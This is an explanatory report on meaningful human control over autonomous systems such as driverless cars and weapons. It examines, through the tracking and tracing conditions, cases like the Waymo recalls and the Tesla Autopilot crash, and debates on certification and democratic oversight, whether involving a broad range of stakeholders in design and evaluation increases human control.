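# Stakeholder involvement in the design and evaluation of autonomous systems, and whether it improves human control

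## Background: human control and the people around an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out tasks with little or no human intervention, such as a driverless car, an armed drone or an AI agent. Since nobody steers such a system from moment to moment, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have asked what it means for humans to control it. One answer, called meaningful human control, came from the debate on autonomous weapons. Under this kind of control, a system responds to human moral reasons and a human remains answerable for what it does, even when nobody is operating it. Some researchers in this tradition add that control improves when stakeholders, meaning anyone who can influence the system or is affected by it, help to design and evaluate it.

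### One car and the people with a claim on it

On 20 November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, announced two recalls, one because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they had not stayed stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In one incident a car tried to overtake police who were forming a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked its way. A day earlier three cars had driven into an active construction zone. The recall documents list eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips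 nationwide.

Several people had a stake in how those cars behaved. The passenger chose little beyond the destination and may have been asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Los Angeles firefighters opening a robotaxi's door to ask a rider whether he was all right. A remote supervisor can help a car in difficulty, but only after learning of the problem. The manufacturer decides what the software does, and the regulator decides where the car may drive. An officer at a roadblock, a road worker or a pedestrian may also have good reason to want the car to stop, despite not being a passenger. Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, the problem was less poor driving overall than a failure to respond to particular people.

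### Why one operator is often not enough

Putting a person in charge of each machine may not be enough to keep it under human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. A person "in the loop" may be able to influence part of what a system does, but not the parts that matter most morally. The person may have too little information or too few options, as when the whole job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Even someone who can change what the machine does may misjudge its abilities or be unable to react well in the time available. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a rule that holds an operator responsible without these is unfair and hard to enforce in court.

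In 2016, a Tesla Model S crashed and killed its driver after its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car was on "Autopilot", a feature that drives the car in some conditions but requires the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. According to *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019), Tesla's defence was that the driver had ignored several warnings to take the wheel. In a narrow sense he was in control throughout, because the car would have slowed if he had braked. But he may have had no proper training for supervising a half-automated car, the name "Autopilot" may have misled him, and he may not have known his own limits as a supervisor. The driver carried the responsibility, although the manufacturer was better placed to know what the car could not do. Writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap, in which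 a machine does harm and it is unclear whether any human can fairly answer for it.

### From autonomous weapons to a general theory

The term "meaningful human control" entered policy through an argument about British drones. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote in a doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human, would be only a small technical step and could be legal. Ministers, meanwhile, assured Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36, a British organisation concerned with the control of weapons, pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this assurance excluded little, because a human always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. The organisation therefore asked for *meaningful* control over *individual attacks* and set out minimum requirements. The operator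 and planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36 with moving human control to the centre of the weapons debate. A number of states that had not taken an interest in calls for a ban took an interest in this idea, partly because people can understand it without technical knowledge. Its popularity also made its meaning less clear. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so that control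 might apply to a whole weapon system, its critical functions or a single strike.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also report a dispute over when a person must be involved. Asaro and O'Connell insisted that a person must make a decision close in time to every attack. Roorda held that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep sufficient control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, because good planning confines the weapon to circumstances in which it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's principle that control in the morally relevant sense does not require a person to be the nearest cause of what happens, but they doubt his confidence in present practice. A commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, the robustness of its software, the likely presence of civilians and the training of its monitors, and an official procedure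 does not guarantee that anyone can. The principle also matters well beyond warfare, because if people can exercise control beforehand and from a distance, designers, inspectors and legislators may be among the controllers.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their theory of human control on work on free will. Fischer and Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

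The *tracking condition* requires that a system's behaviour changes with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Robert Nozick's account of knowledge supplies the exact form, which turns on what would happen if things were different. Suppose that a commander wants to avoid an attack if children are at the target. Then the following must hold:

- if children were present, the system would register them;
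- if no children were present, it would not register any;
- if the commander's moral reasons changed, because of these facts or others, the system's behaviour would change accordingly.

A system's good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking. One image classifier reliably distinguished wolves from huskies, but it relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking doesn't have to be perfect, but people have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

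The *tracing condition* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who cannot properly control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. With complex machines, the responsible person may not be the operator. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility for an accident may lie with one of them. The condition fails when understanding and responsibility belong to different people, for instance when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave its use to commanders, who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Tracing is meant to ensure that somebody involved is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who is responsible afterwards.

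A mercury thermometer illustrates both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used it for tracking, and Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, extended it to tracing. The column rises and falls with the temperature of the room and doesn't respond to humidity, so it tracks only temperature. Tracing would fail if the column moved at random, or if the person reading it didn't know that mercury expands with heat. Tracking is harder for a car in traffic than for a thermometer, because the car has to respond to the conflicting reasons of many people rather than to one undisputed quantity.

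On this account, the Waymo car at the roadblock failed to track the police's reasons. It is harder to tell from outside whether tracing failed too, since somebody at the company may have understood the car's limits and accepted responsibility for them.

The theory does not specify whose reasons a system should track; Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people must decide this case by case. The theory also allows that a system under meaningful human control can be used wrongly. For example, a commander who knowingly sends a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to gain an advantage has it under meaningful human control and is culpable for the attack.

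### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered the many possible reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. They began with John Michon's 1985 model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into operational control (steering, braking), tactical manoeuvring and strategic planning. They matched it to a distinction from the philosophy of action between proximal intentions, which concern what one is doing now, and distal intentions, which are plans. Michon's model covers only the driver, but they extended it to include other people's norms and values, which also shape what a car does.

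| Kind of reason | Example in a car | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | To brake, or to steer left | The driver |
| Plan | To get home safely tonight | The driver or passenger |
| Norm | To stop and help after an accident | Legislators and regulators |
| Value | The safety of everyone on the road | Society at large |

Proximal means close to the system's moment-to-moment operation, and distal means far from it. Distance is measured by time and complexity. A plan to drive home, for example, consists of many smaller intentions to turn, slow down and accelerate, and takes effect only through them. Only the relative order matters, so an engineer on Earth who steers a rover on Mars has a proximal intention even though the signal takes some 14 minutes to arrive. The scale is continuous, so the categories are less distinct than a table suggests. *Principles and Framework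 for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) places the remote supervisor on the boundary between proximal and distal, and the designers and manufacturers just beyond it.

People often have a distal reason without a proximal one. A taxi or train passenger plans to arrive somewhere but leaves the braking to someone else. A robotaxi passenger does the same, but no human driver holds the proximal intentions either, so the car has to be designed to respond to the passenger's relevant reasons.

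The scale also shows more precisely what went wrong in the Tesla crash. The car responded to the driver's proximal intentions, since it would have obeyed the brake pedal, but not to his distal intention of arriving alive. A car built to track that intention might have noticed that he was not reacting, slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes the system more responsive to the right reasons.

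They sketch a simple rule for conflicts, in which the system follows the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their fictional example, a tired man called John passes the scene of an accident and wants to drive on. The law obliges him to help, so his car overrides the accelerator, pulls over and calls the emergency services. Many readers will object to this, and the authors say they are not campaigning for such a car. A different rule could give the driver's freedom more weight, because the scale only orders reasons from proximal to distal, and people still have to decide which should take priority.

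### Experts and affected persons

The people who do not operate the system directly fall into two groups, and an argument for involving one group does not automatically apply to the other. Domain experts, such as nurses, firefighters, military lawyers, and traffic officers who know how rolling roadblocks unfold, have professional knowledge of the setting in which the system works. Affected people are those whose lives or values the system touches, often without their having chosen to use it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of pedestrians on the pavement who have to deal with automated vehicles.

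The case for involving an expert depends on the expert being right. A traffic officer who is mistaken about how drivers respond to hand signals adds nothing to the car's design and may make it worse. A pedestrian does not need technical knowledge to contribute a reason that the car ought to track, such as not wanting to step off the kerb in fear. But having that reason does not make the pedestrian a good judge of whether a given braking system will work. Experts therefore matter mainly for tracing and for the facts that a system must register, while affected people matter mainly for whose moral reasons it tracks. Some people belong to both groups, such as a road worker who knows how crews mark a closed lane and may also be hit by the car.

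### Degrees of participation

Involving such people can mean anything from giving them information to letting them make the decision. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the United States government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, ranked the possibilities on a ladder of eight rungs in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the bottom two rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials use meetings to win support or to correct the participants' attitudes, which Arnstein did not count as participation. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may hear and speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), participants negotiate with the authorities, hold most of the votes, or run the programme themselves.

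For a driverless taxi service, a notice to residents would be informing, a public hearing would be consultation, and a seat on an advisory board that the company may ignore would be placation. Partnership would begin where residents and the company had to agree before the cars could enter a street. These levels differ in decision authority, meaning participants' power to change what the company builds, not just to be heard. Many researchers now use "co-creation" for work in which stakeholders help make design or evaluation decisions rather than only comment on finished ones, though projects under that name can give stakeholders quite different amounts of authority.

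Arnstein conceded that eight rungs were a simplification and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. The ladder is also limited for questions of control because it measures who has power over a decision, not the quality of the result. Residents with full authority could still adopt a rule that no car can follow. Acceptance, design quality and control are separate outcomes. A consultation may make people more willing to accept a system even if the system stays the same, and a change may improve the design without making any human better able to direct or correct it.

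Participatory design developed in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. The computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union to help its members understand and bargain over the computer systems that employers were introducing. In the 1980s, researchers in the UTOPIA project worked with Nordic graphic workers, who tested mock-ups of page-layout tools before programmers wrote the software. These workers were both experts and people affected by the systems, and they had union support. A pedestrian who encounters a driverless car is also affected by the system, but usually lacks both the expertise and the bargaining power these workers had.

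Value sensitive design emerged in the United States in the 1990s, mainly through the work of Batya Friedman. It is a method for identifying stakeholders and their values and accounting for them throughout the design process. It includes indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a technology but never use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on its belief that ethical aims should shape a technology while it is being designed, and so wrote tracking and tracing as requirements for designers. Value sensitive design does not in itself give stakeholders a vote, and Calvert regards it as a set of enabling principles rather than an account of control.

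This report examines Calvert's claim that an autonomous system is under more meaningful human control when a broad range of stakeholders far from its operation take part in both its design and its evaluation. Calvert argues that these stakeholders bring in more human values and reasons, and that some of them know enough to influence the system for the better.

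## Why involving more people should increase control: the theoretical argument

### Where the principle comes from

Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, developed his claim about stakeholders by combining existing theories. He first reviewed how researchers had applied meaningful human control in defence, automated driving and healthcare, three fields from a shortlist of seven safety-critical ones. He then compared meaningful human control with five related ideas, including certification, value sensitive design and "contestable AI" (AI whose decisions people can challenge). He drew nine principles from these two reviews and used them to build a general framework for any autonomous system. In this method, called conceptual synthesis, a researcher breaks theories into their parts, compares the parts and combines those that agree into a new model.

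Calvert also consulted six experts on the ethics of AI and on autonomous systems. They advised him on which related ideas to include, whether he had missed any and how widely to search, so their advice is not evidence about whether involving stakeholders works. He states that he collected no data.

Calvert's principle of co-creation and broad stakeholder involvement requires "a broad distal involvement of relevant stakeholders" in both the design and the evaluation of a system. He gives two motives, to include more human values and more knowledgeable people, but does not argue for either at length. He had found versions of the idea in several of the theories he reviewed. For example, value sensitive design encourages stakeholders and designers to work together, and contestable AI gives outsiders tools to scrutinise a system.

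This agreement about stakeholders is weaker support than agreement between independent theories would be, because value sensitive design had already shaped Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control. Also, a synthesis can show only that a principle fits what others have written. Whether control increases when more people take part depends on assumptions that Calvert leaves unstated.

### Three layers and two kinds of updating

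Calvert's framework sorts everyone who can influence a system into three layers by how close they are to its operation. The innermost layer contains the technology, its user and any remote supervisor. The middle layer contains the designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the environment in which the system works, including other people present. The outermost layer contains government, regulators and society.

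Systems and their users improve in two ways. *Proximal updating* is learning from experience, as when a driver learns how a car behaves or the software adjusts to new data. *Distal updating* is a deliberate change to a system, or to its operator's role, made by people far from its operation, as when a manufacturer changes its cars' software after a run of incidents or a regulator orders new training for remote supervisors. Distal updating connects evaluation to design, because people find out how the system behaves, decide that it should behave differently and have it changed.

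A pedestrian belongs to two layers of this scheme. One is the middle layer, that of people on the street, where Calvert expects encounters with the machine to produce some learning but generally no deliberate redesign. The other is the outermost layer, society, whose members can put pressure on regulators and manufacturers, usually after something has gone wrong. Calvert deliberately leaves aside how society forms its views. A pedestrian's bad experience therefore normally influences the software through public complaint and an official's decision. Co-creation would give pedestrians a more direct way to influence it, before anyone gets hurt. That may be the best reason for the principle, although Calvert does not put it this way.

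Calvert illustrates the framework with AI that diagnoses patients. The developers first set out the legal and ethical constraints and decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is responsible for a diagnosis. Next they decide when a human must step in, for example by requiring a doctor's approval before treatment or by alerting staff when the software's confidence is low. Then doctors, administrators, regulators and patient groups help validate and refine the result. Patients join only at this last stage, even though the principle asks for stakeholders in design as well as evaluation. Calvert does not say what happens if they object.

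### The argument in eight premises

The two motives support the conclusion only with some additions. The first motive leads from values to tracking:

1. Humans have more control over a system when its behaviour responds better to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
2. A system can respond only to reasons that someone has identified.
3. Affected people know relevant reasons that designers miss.
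4. When affected people take part, designers learn these reasons and the system comes to respond to them.

The second leads from knowledge to tracing:

5. Humans have more control when people who understand a system, and can act on it, accept responsibility for it.
6. Some people outside the design team know enough to detect faults that insiders miss.
7. When these people detect a fault, they can get the system changed.
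8. Their involvement does not obscure who is responsible.

Premises 1 and 5 follow from the definition of meaningful human control if tracking and tracing are treated as criteria that a system can meet to different degrees, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven presented them as necessary conditions, which a system either meets or doesn't. Under that version, it would make little sense to say that a workshop with residents had given people *more* control over a car.

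Premise 2 may be too strong as a claim about design, because software that learns from examples might respond to a reason that nobody wrote down, such as a cyclist's wish for more room on a wet road. But the original definition, as quoted in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025), requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to moral reasons. A developer cannot demonstrate responsiveness to a reason that nobody has named, because nobody would know what to test. The premise therefore holds more firmly for evaluation than for design, which gives some support to Calvert's insistence on involving people in both.

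The remaining premises carry most of the argument, and each has its critics.

### Control from a distance

Both lines of argument assume that people far from a machine can control it, as does Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's claim that a system's autonomy and human control over it can rise together. They define the system as the car, its driver, other road users, the road, the signs and the law. Planners and legislators express their intentions through traffic lights and speed limits. A human driver follows those intentions when attentive and willing, but a well-designed automated car could follow them every time, so people would have more influence over the driving while doing less of it.

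Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that responsiveness to reasons is a property of the whole system, so the car itself does not have to understand reasons. Other people in the system, or careful design, can supply what the software lacks.

In one of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's fictional examples, a driver called Lucy, who dislikes automation, insists on steering herself home through thick fog. Her car swerves around a wreck that she hasn't seen, overriding her immediate intention to drive straight on but serving her plan to get home safely. If a law had banned manual driving as unsafe, the car could have prevented her from steering at all. Both versions count as human control in their sense, but in the second, legislators gain control and Lucy loses it. A claim that human control has increased therefore leaves open whose control has increased.

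They also warn that, on the older view of control from traffic psychology, a person who merely sets a general plan may count as being in control while holding "very loose reins", without understanding the processes that carry out the plan. This warning applies to their own proposal too, since a resident who once told a company that streets should feel safe could count as being in control in the same way. Such a remark amounts to control only if the car's behaviour depends on it.

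Merel Ekelhof's study of military targeting (2019) is a worked example of control at a distance. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, summarises it step by step. A pilot is to bomb a military compound at night, in cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, specialists provide a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the damage to civilians, a recommended mix of weapons, the intended points of impact and a weather forecast. The mission then has six steps:

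- *find*: the pilot flies to the area from which the weapon can reach the target;
- *fix*: instruments confirm the target, and the pilot relies on the earlier checks;
- *track*: the pilot keeps the target within reach, which is simple when it is a building;
- *target*: the pilot enters data that legal and military experts have already approved;
- *engage*: a computer suggests the moment, the pilot authorises release, and the bombs guide themselves by GPS;
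- *assess*: the pilot tries to judge the damage, which the cloud may hide.

The pilot decides very little in this case. Umbrello concludes that the military as an organisation controls the strike, and that other people's plans limit the autonomy of any weapon it uses. He adds a second level of control, where designers make the weapon respond to the right reasons.

Ekelhof's example supports the idea that many people can share control at a distance. Everyone in the chain has a task, training for it and a recognised place in the organisation, while the people who live near the compound are not in the chain. The example therefore favours involving domain experts with defined roles, but it gives no reason to think that adding affected people would increase control.

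A long chain does not guarantee a good decision either. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, recalls that in 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a supply warehouse, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake. Anyone who had visited the embassy could have corrected the map. Premise 6 attributes this kind of knowledge to outsiders, but an air force is unlikely to show its target list to residents of the city it is bombing.

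Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues (2021) treated accountability as part of control and thought earlier work had focused too much on one operator and one weapon. As Calvert describes it, their framework of comprehensive human oversight has a technical layer, a socio-technical layer in which people work with the technology, and a governance layer in which institutions supervise that work. The framework divides each layer into the periods before, during and after a weapon's deployment, which gives nine blocks, each with its own component of control. Calvert applied the idea of layers beyond weapons.

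Verdiesen and colleagues adopt a definition of accountability in which one party is accountable to another only if the second can control the first. This sets a demanding test for co-creation, because residents who advise a taxi company control it, in this sense, only if the company has to answer to them. Calvert's principle does not include that requirement, and his framework gives the power to enforce changes mainly to regulators.

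### What people want and what they have reason to want

Premise 3 is that affected people know relevant reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes two meanings of "reason". A *motivating reason* is the reason for which someone acts, usually a belief combined with a desire. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Conversely, she could know that rain is coming but fail to see that this is a reason to take an umbrella.

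Veluwenkamp argues that writers on meaningful human control have generally described tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons, when they should have described it in terms of normative reasons. He draws on the theory of responsibility that underlies the tracking condition. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes it will give her a high. But she lacks control, according to the theory, because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has for stopping. A machine meant to extend human control should likewise respond to the reasons people have, which may differ from the reasons they think they have.

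This is a difficulty for co-creation because people in workshops and surveys report what they want and believe. A resident may ask for cars to stop whenever a pedestrian comes near the kerb, unaware that frequent sudden stops would cause collisions. A company that followed the request would track the resident's motivating reasons but miss the normative ones.

Stakeholders still have a role under this objection, but a different one. Somebody has to find out what the normative reasons are, and many of them are facts about people's lives that designers don't know, for example that a blind pedestrian cannot see a car's signal, or that children use a certain street at noon. Designers should treat what participants say as evidence of these reasons and check it like any other evidence. During evaluation, participants may also withdraw a request once they have seen its effects.

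Kozlovski gives a reason to think that Veluwenkamp's rule is too strict. Suppose a gambling addict tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he plans to spend his child's college fund. The normative reasons are against the trip, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. Refusing does seem right when the owner wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. People's actual choices therefore seem to deserve weight sometimes, even when they are bad, but no one has a general rule for when they do. This leaves some room for involving stakeholders because their wishes count, and not only because of the information they can provide.

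Veluwenkamp's second argument threatens the link between the two halves of Calvert's case. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone in the same circumstances. One example is the fact that a trip would make somebody happy. An *agent-relative* reason belongs to a particular person, as when I should visit a woman because she is my mother. If all reasons are agent-neutral, a car cannot respond to the pedestrian's reasons rather than the designer's, so we cannot use its responsiveness to identify who is responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp thinks the best solution is to determine responsibility by tracing alone.

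On that view, including more values could make a car behave better without helping to close a responsibility gap. The view would also weaken a common argument for inviting affected people, which is that the relevant reasons are *theirs*. They would be invited only for what they know, so an expert who knew the same facts could replace them.

### When the reasons run out

Even designers who have learned every relevant reason may not know what the system should do. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*, where the reasons for two options do not make either one better, but do not make them equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Tossing a coin would be a reasonable way to choose between two identical tins of soup, but not between these careers.

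Ordinary design decisions can have the same structure. A driverless car that drives slowly past pedestrians respects their sense of safety but delays its passengers, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. Kozlovski finds that no existing proposal for tracking deals with this. Normative reasons alone can fail to settle a choice, and so can restricting a system to a limited set of moral situations. He considers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale a further refinement because it gives a system a way to rank reasons, but he does not think it solves the problem.

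Broad involvement could make such cases more common, because each new group may bring considerations that are hard to compare with the others. Identifying more reasons therefore helps only if there is also a legitimate way to choose between them. Some projects do this by combining participants' votes. Ruth Chang, another philosopher in the debate, holds that a person facing such a choice can commit to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. If her view applies to public technology, it matters who gets to commit. A company that collects residents' reasons but makes every close call itself still controls the decisions that those reasons do not settle.

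### Being heard and getting something changed

Premises 4 and 7 both assume that participants' contributions have an effect. This assumption needs an argument because, in Calvert's view, value sensitive design only enables control. That method identifies people's values, which is also the first motive for co-creation. By his standard, then, collecting values prepares for control, which begins only when the system responds to those values. The argument is weakest at the step from collecting values to making the system respond to them. Calvert says that tracking is the harder condition to capture in his framework, and he leaves the technical design that would achieve it to others.

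American public agencies use AI in decisions about food assistance, child removal and police surveillance, and community workshops and public hearings have become a prominent safeguard. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that agencies have become very good at documenting what communities say without letting it limit their own power. Officials record the part of people's knowledge that fits their forms and procedures and leave out the rest. Participation then improves the agency's information, but the agency keeps the authority to decide.

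That would damage premise 7 but only partly damage premise 4. An agency that keeps all its authority may still use better information to build a better system, so tracking could improve even if participants cannot force any changes. The second half of Calvert's case is harder to sustain without that power, because an outsider who sees a fault but cannot get anyone to correct it adds knowledge without increasing control over the system.

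Kozlovski takes up an example from work on responsibility that makes the same point on a small scale. Herbert, a personnel manager with the final say on hiring, follows the advice of an accredited computer program and rejects a candidate called April. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't, and he has no access to its reasoning. He cannot explain the discrimination, and Kozlovski argues that it would be unfair to blame him for it. In another version, without the program, April files a complaint and a panel investigates. If the two versions are combined, April could notice something that Herbert could not, despite knowing nothing about the software, but her complaint would lead to an investigation only because there is a panel to carry it out.

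Research on contestable AI offers one way to meet the objection. Its features, according to Kars Alfrink and colleagues (2022), include human review, channels for requesting intervention, and tools that let affected people or third parties scrutinise a system. In Calvert's summary, the people who handle the requests must have the authority and ability to reverse earlier decisions. Arrangements like these make premise 7 much more plausible, but a developer can invite a wide range of people to take part without making such arrangements.

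### Too many hands

The more people who contribute to a decision, the harder it can be to say who is responsible for it. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, and it bears on premise 8. After an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018, the candidates for responsibility included the designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who had allowed such cars on the road and the company itself. If a panel of residents had approved the tests, it would have been another candidate.

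An earlier accident shows what can happen when many people are involved but the person who needs a critical fact doesn't have it. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Cummings explains that a controller on a surveillance aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was speaking to the fighter pilots, did not know this. One investigation counted 130 contributing human errors.

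Veluwenkamp separates two worries that writers often confuse: whether the right person is responsible at all, and whether anybody can find out who that is. Wide participation mainly makes it harder to identify that person. Tracing requires only that *at least one* person understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, so an engineer who meets this condition still meets it after residents join the project.

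However, an engineer who would have refused to approve a doubtful feature may let it pass because a stakeholder panel liked it, and may later use the panel's approval to justify the decision. The engineer would still be the one who understands the system, but the sense of responsibility would have shifted to the panel. Tracing is supposed to prevent this separation.

Outsiders will seldom satisfy the tracing condition. A pedestrian who joins a design workshop does not accept moral responsibility for how the car behaves, and it would be unfair to ask for that. Their knowledge helps indirectly, by improving the understanding of someone who is already responsible. Calvert's phrase about including knowledgeable people leaves out this step, which requires a named person who must listen to them.

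His framework contains a partial remedy. Under it, developers map the chain of control from each person to the machine, check whether each person has the knowledge and ability their role requires, and consider training or licences where they don't. In earlier work on automated driving, he and colleagues proposed a way to score how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. A project that kept such a map and recorded who decided what could have many participants and still be clear about who is responsible. Without such a map, premise 8 is doubtful.

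### Certification as an alternative

Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks meaningful human control, which she calls "illusory", is the wrong goal, at least for weapons. People take about half a second to react even when they are fully attentive, and under time pressure they overlook information and fall into familiar biases. They are therefore likely to make mistakes if asked to supervise a weapon in its last seconds of flight.

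She proposes *meaningful human certification*, which has two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and states under what conditions. At the design layer, the makers and the military must prove that the weapon identifies targets, reacts to unexpected events and respects the rules of engagement better than humans would in similar circumstances. She would also end the American practice of shielding weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

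Calvert answers that certification is a form of meaningful human control. The certifier is a human with a role and a responsibility, which fits the tracing condition, and acts at a distance, like other distal stakeholders. This answer seems right, though limited, because Cummings directs most of her criticism at people who must act in the moment, and she says that the most meaningful control over offensive weapons is deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

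But the reply does not support *broad* involvement. A few competent certifiers with the power to reject a design might provide more control than a large group of stakeholders without that power. Cummings puts the burden of proof on industry and the military, and her scheme gives no role to the people a weapon might harm.

There are still two reasons to involve more people. First, in a 2019 article, Cummings admitted that nobody had solved the problem of certifying such systems, civilian or military, because engineers did not know how to test them for every kind of error or predict what they would do in unforeseen conditions. The technology has changed a great deal since, but foreseeing every situation is still difficult, so it makes sense to ask people who know different situations. Second, a certifier needs a standard, and "better than a human" does not specify what counts as better. If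 Waymo's safety figures are right, its cars would pass a test based on crashes, yet they drove into closed lanes and failed to stay stopped for police. A traffic officer or a road worker could have told the certifier to test for these failures.

So certification and participation serve different purposes. Outsiders can help decide what must be demonstrated about a system, and the certifier can refuse approval until that has been done. Calvert's two motives are more convincing when a certifier has this power.

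### Whether participation is the right remedy

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. He argues that wider participation does not answer a genuine demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it creates injustices. He also argues that it is morally short-sighted, produces popular oversights of its own, and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate the call. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

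His first and last objections concern legitimacy and justice, and someone could accept both and still believe that participation improves control. The other three are harder for Calvert to set aside. If regulators already represent the public, a second set of participants may add cost but little information. And if a popular process overlooks people the majority does not think about, it will miss relevant reasons, the failure that participation was supposed to correct according to premise 3.

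Himmelreich's alternative is also compatible with much of Calvert's framework, where regulators are best placed to enforce a distal update. A regulator that listens well and has the power to act might satisfy premises 6 and 7 without any resident attending a design meeting. *Power to the People?* (2022), which is more sympathetic to participation in AI, likewise concludes that some decisions belong with democratic institutions and the law. Its example is the coercive enforcement of law, which needs stronger legitimacy than participation can provide.

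In defence of participation, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, regard eight sceptical arguments as plausible misconceptions, while granting that democratizing AI may have drawbacks. *The urban right to AI* (2026) addresses three practical objections to participation in decisions about AI in public spaces. On cost, it replies that cities already pay for consultation on roads and buildings, and that the expense should be compared with the cost of a harmful system that they later have to repair. On expertise, it proposes that residents decide the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and that experts work within them. It accepts that organised interests can capture a participatory body, and calls for clear rules and for training so that participants can engage effectively.

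The proposed division of labour suits Calvert's argument well. Residents decide questions of value and experts decide technical ones, so residents don't have to choose a braking threshold. In practice, decisions about acceptable risk cannot be separated entirely from the engineering. A risk limit that sounds modest may be impossible to meet, and residents would need experts to tell them so and would have to decide whether to believe them.

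### The empirical premises

Premises 1 and 5 are matters of definition, and premise 2 is almost one when applied to testing. The other five are claims about how people and organisations behave, although premise 3 also contains a moral judgement about which reasons are relevant.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 3. Affected people know relevant reasons that designers miss | Designers working alone produce the same list of reasons, or participants add only wishes that turn out to rest on mistakes |
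| 4. The system comes to respond to these reasons | Designers record the reasons and the system behaves as it would have done anyway |
| 6. Outsiders detect faults that insiders miss | Internal testing finds the same faults as early and as reliably |
| 7. Outsiders can get the system changed | Companies and agencies receive good reports and leave the system as it was |
| 8. Responsibility stays clear | Responsible staff defer to participants, or investigators cannot establish who decided what |

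Calvert's synthesis provides no evidence for any of the five. Researchers can test some of them with experiments and comparisons between projects, but the record of systems in use is the better place to look for changes that outsiders forced. *Power to the People?* notes that the benefits of participation are hard to measure and to attribute, especially when participants and developers learn from each other over a long period.

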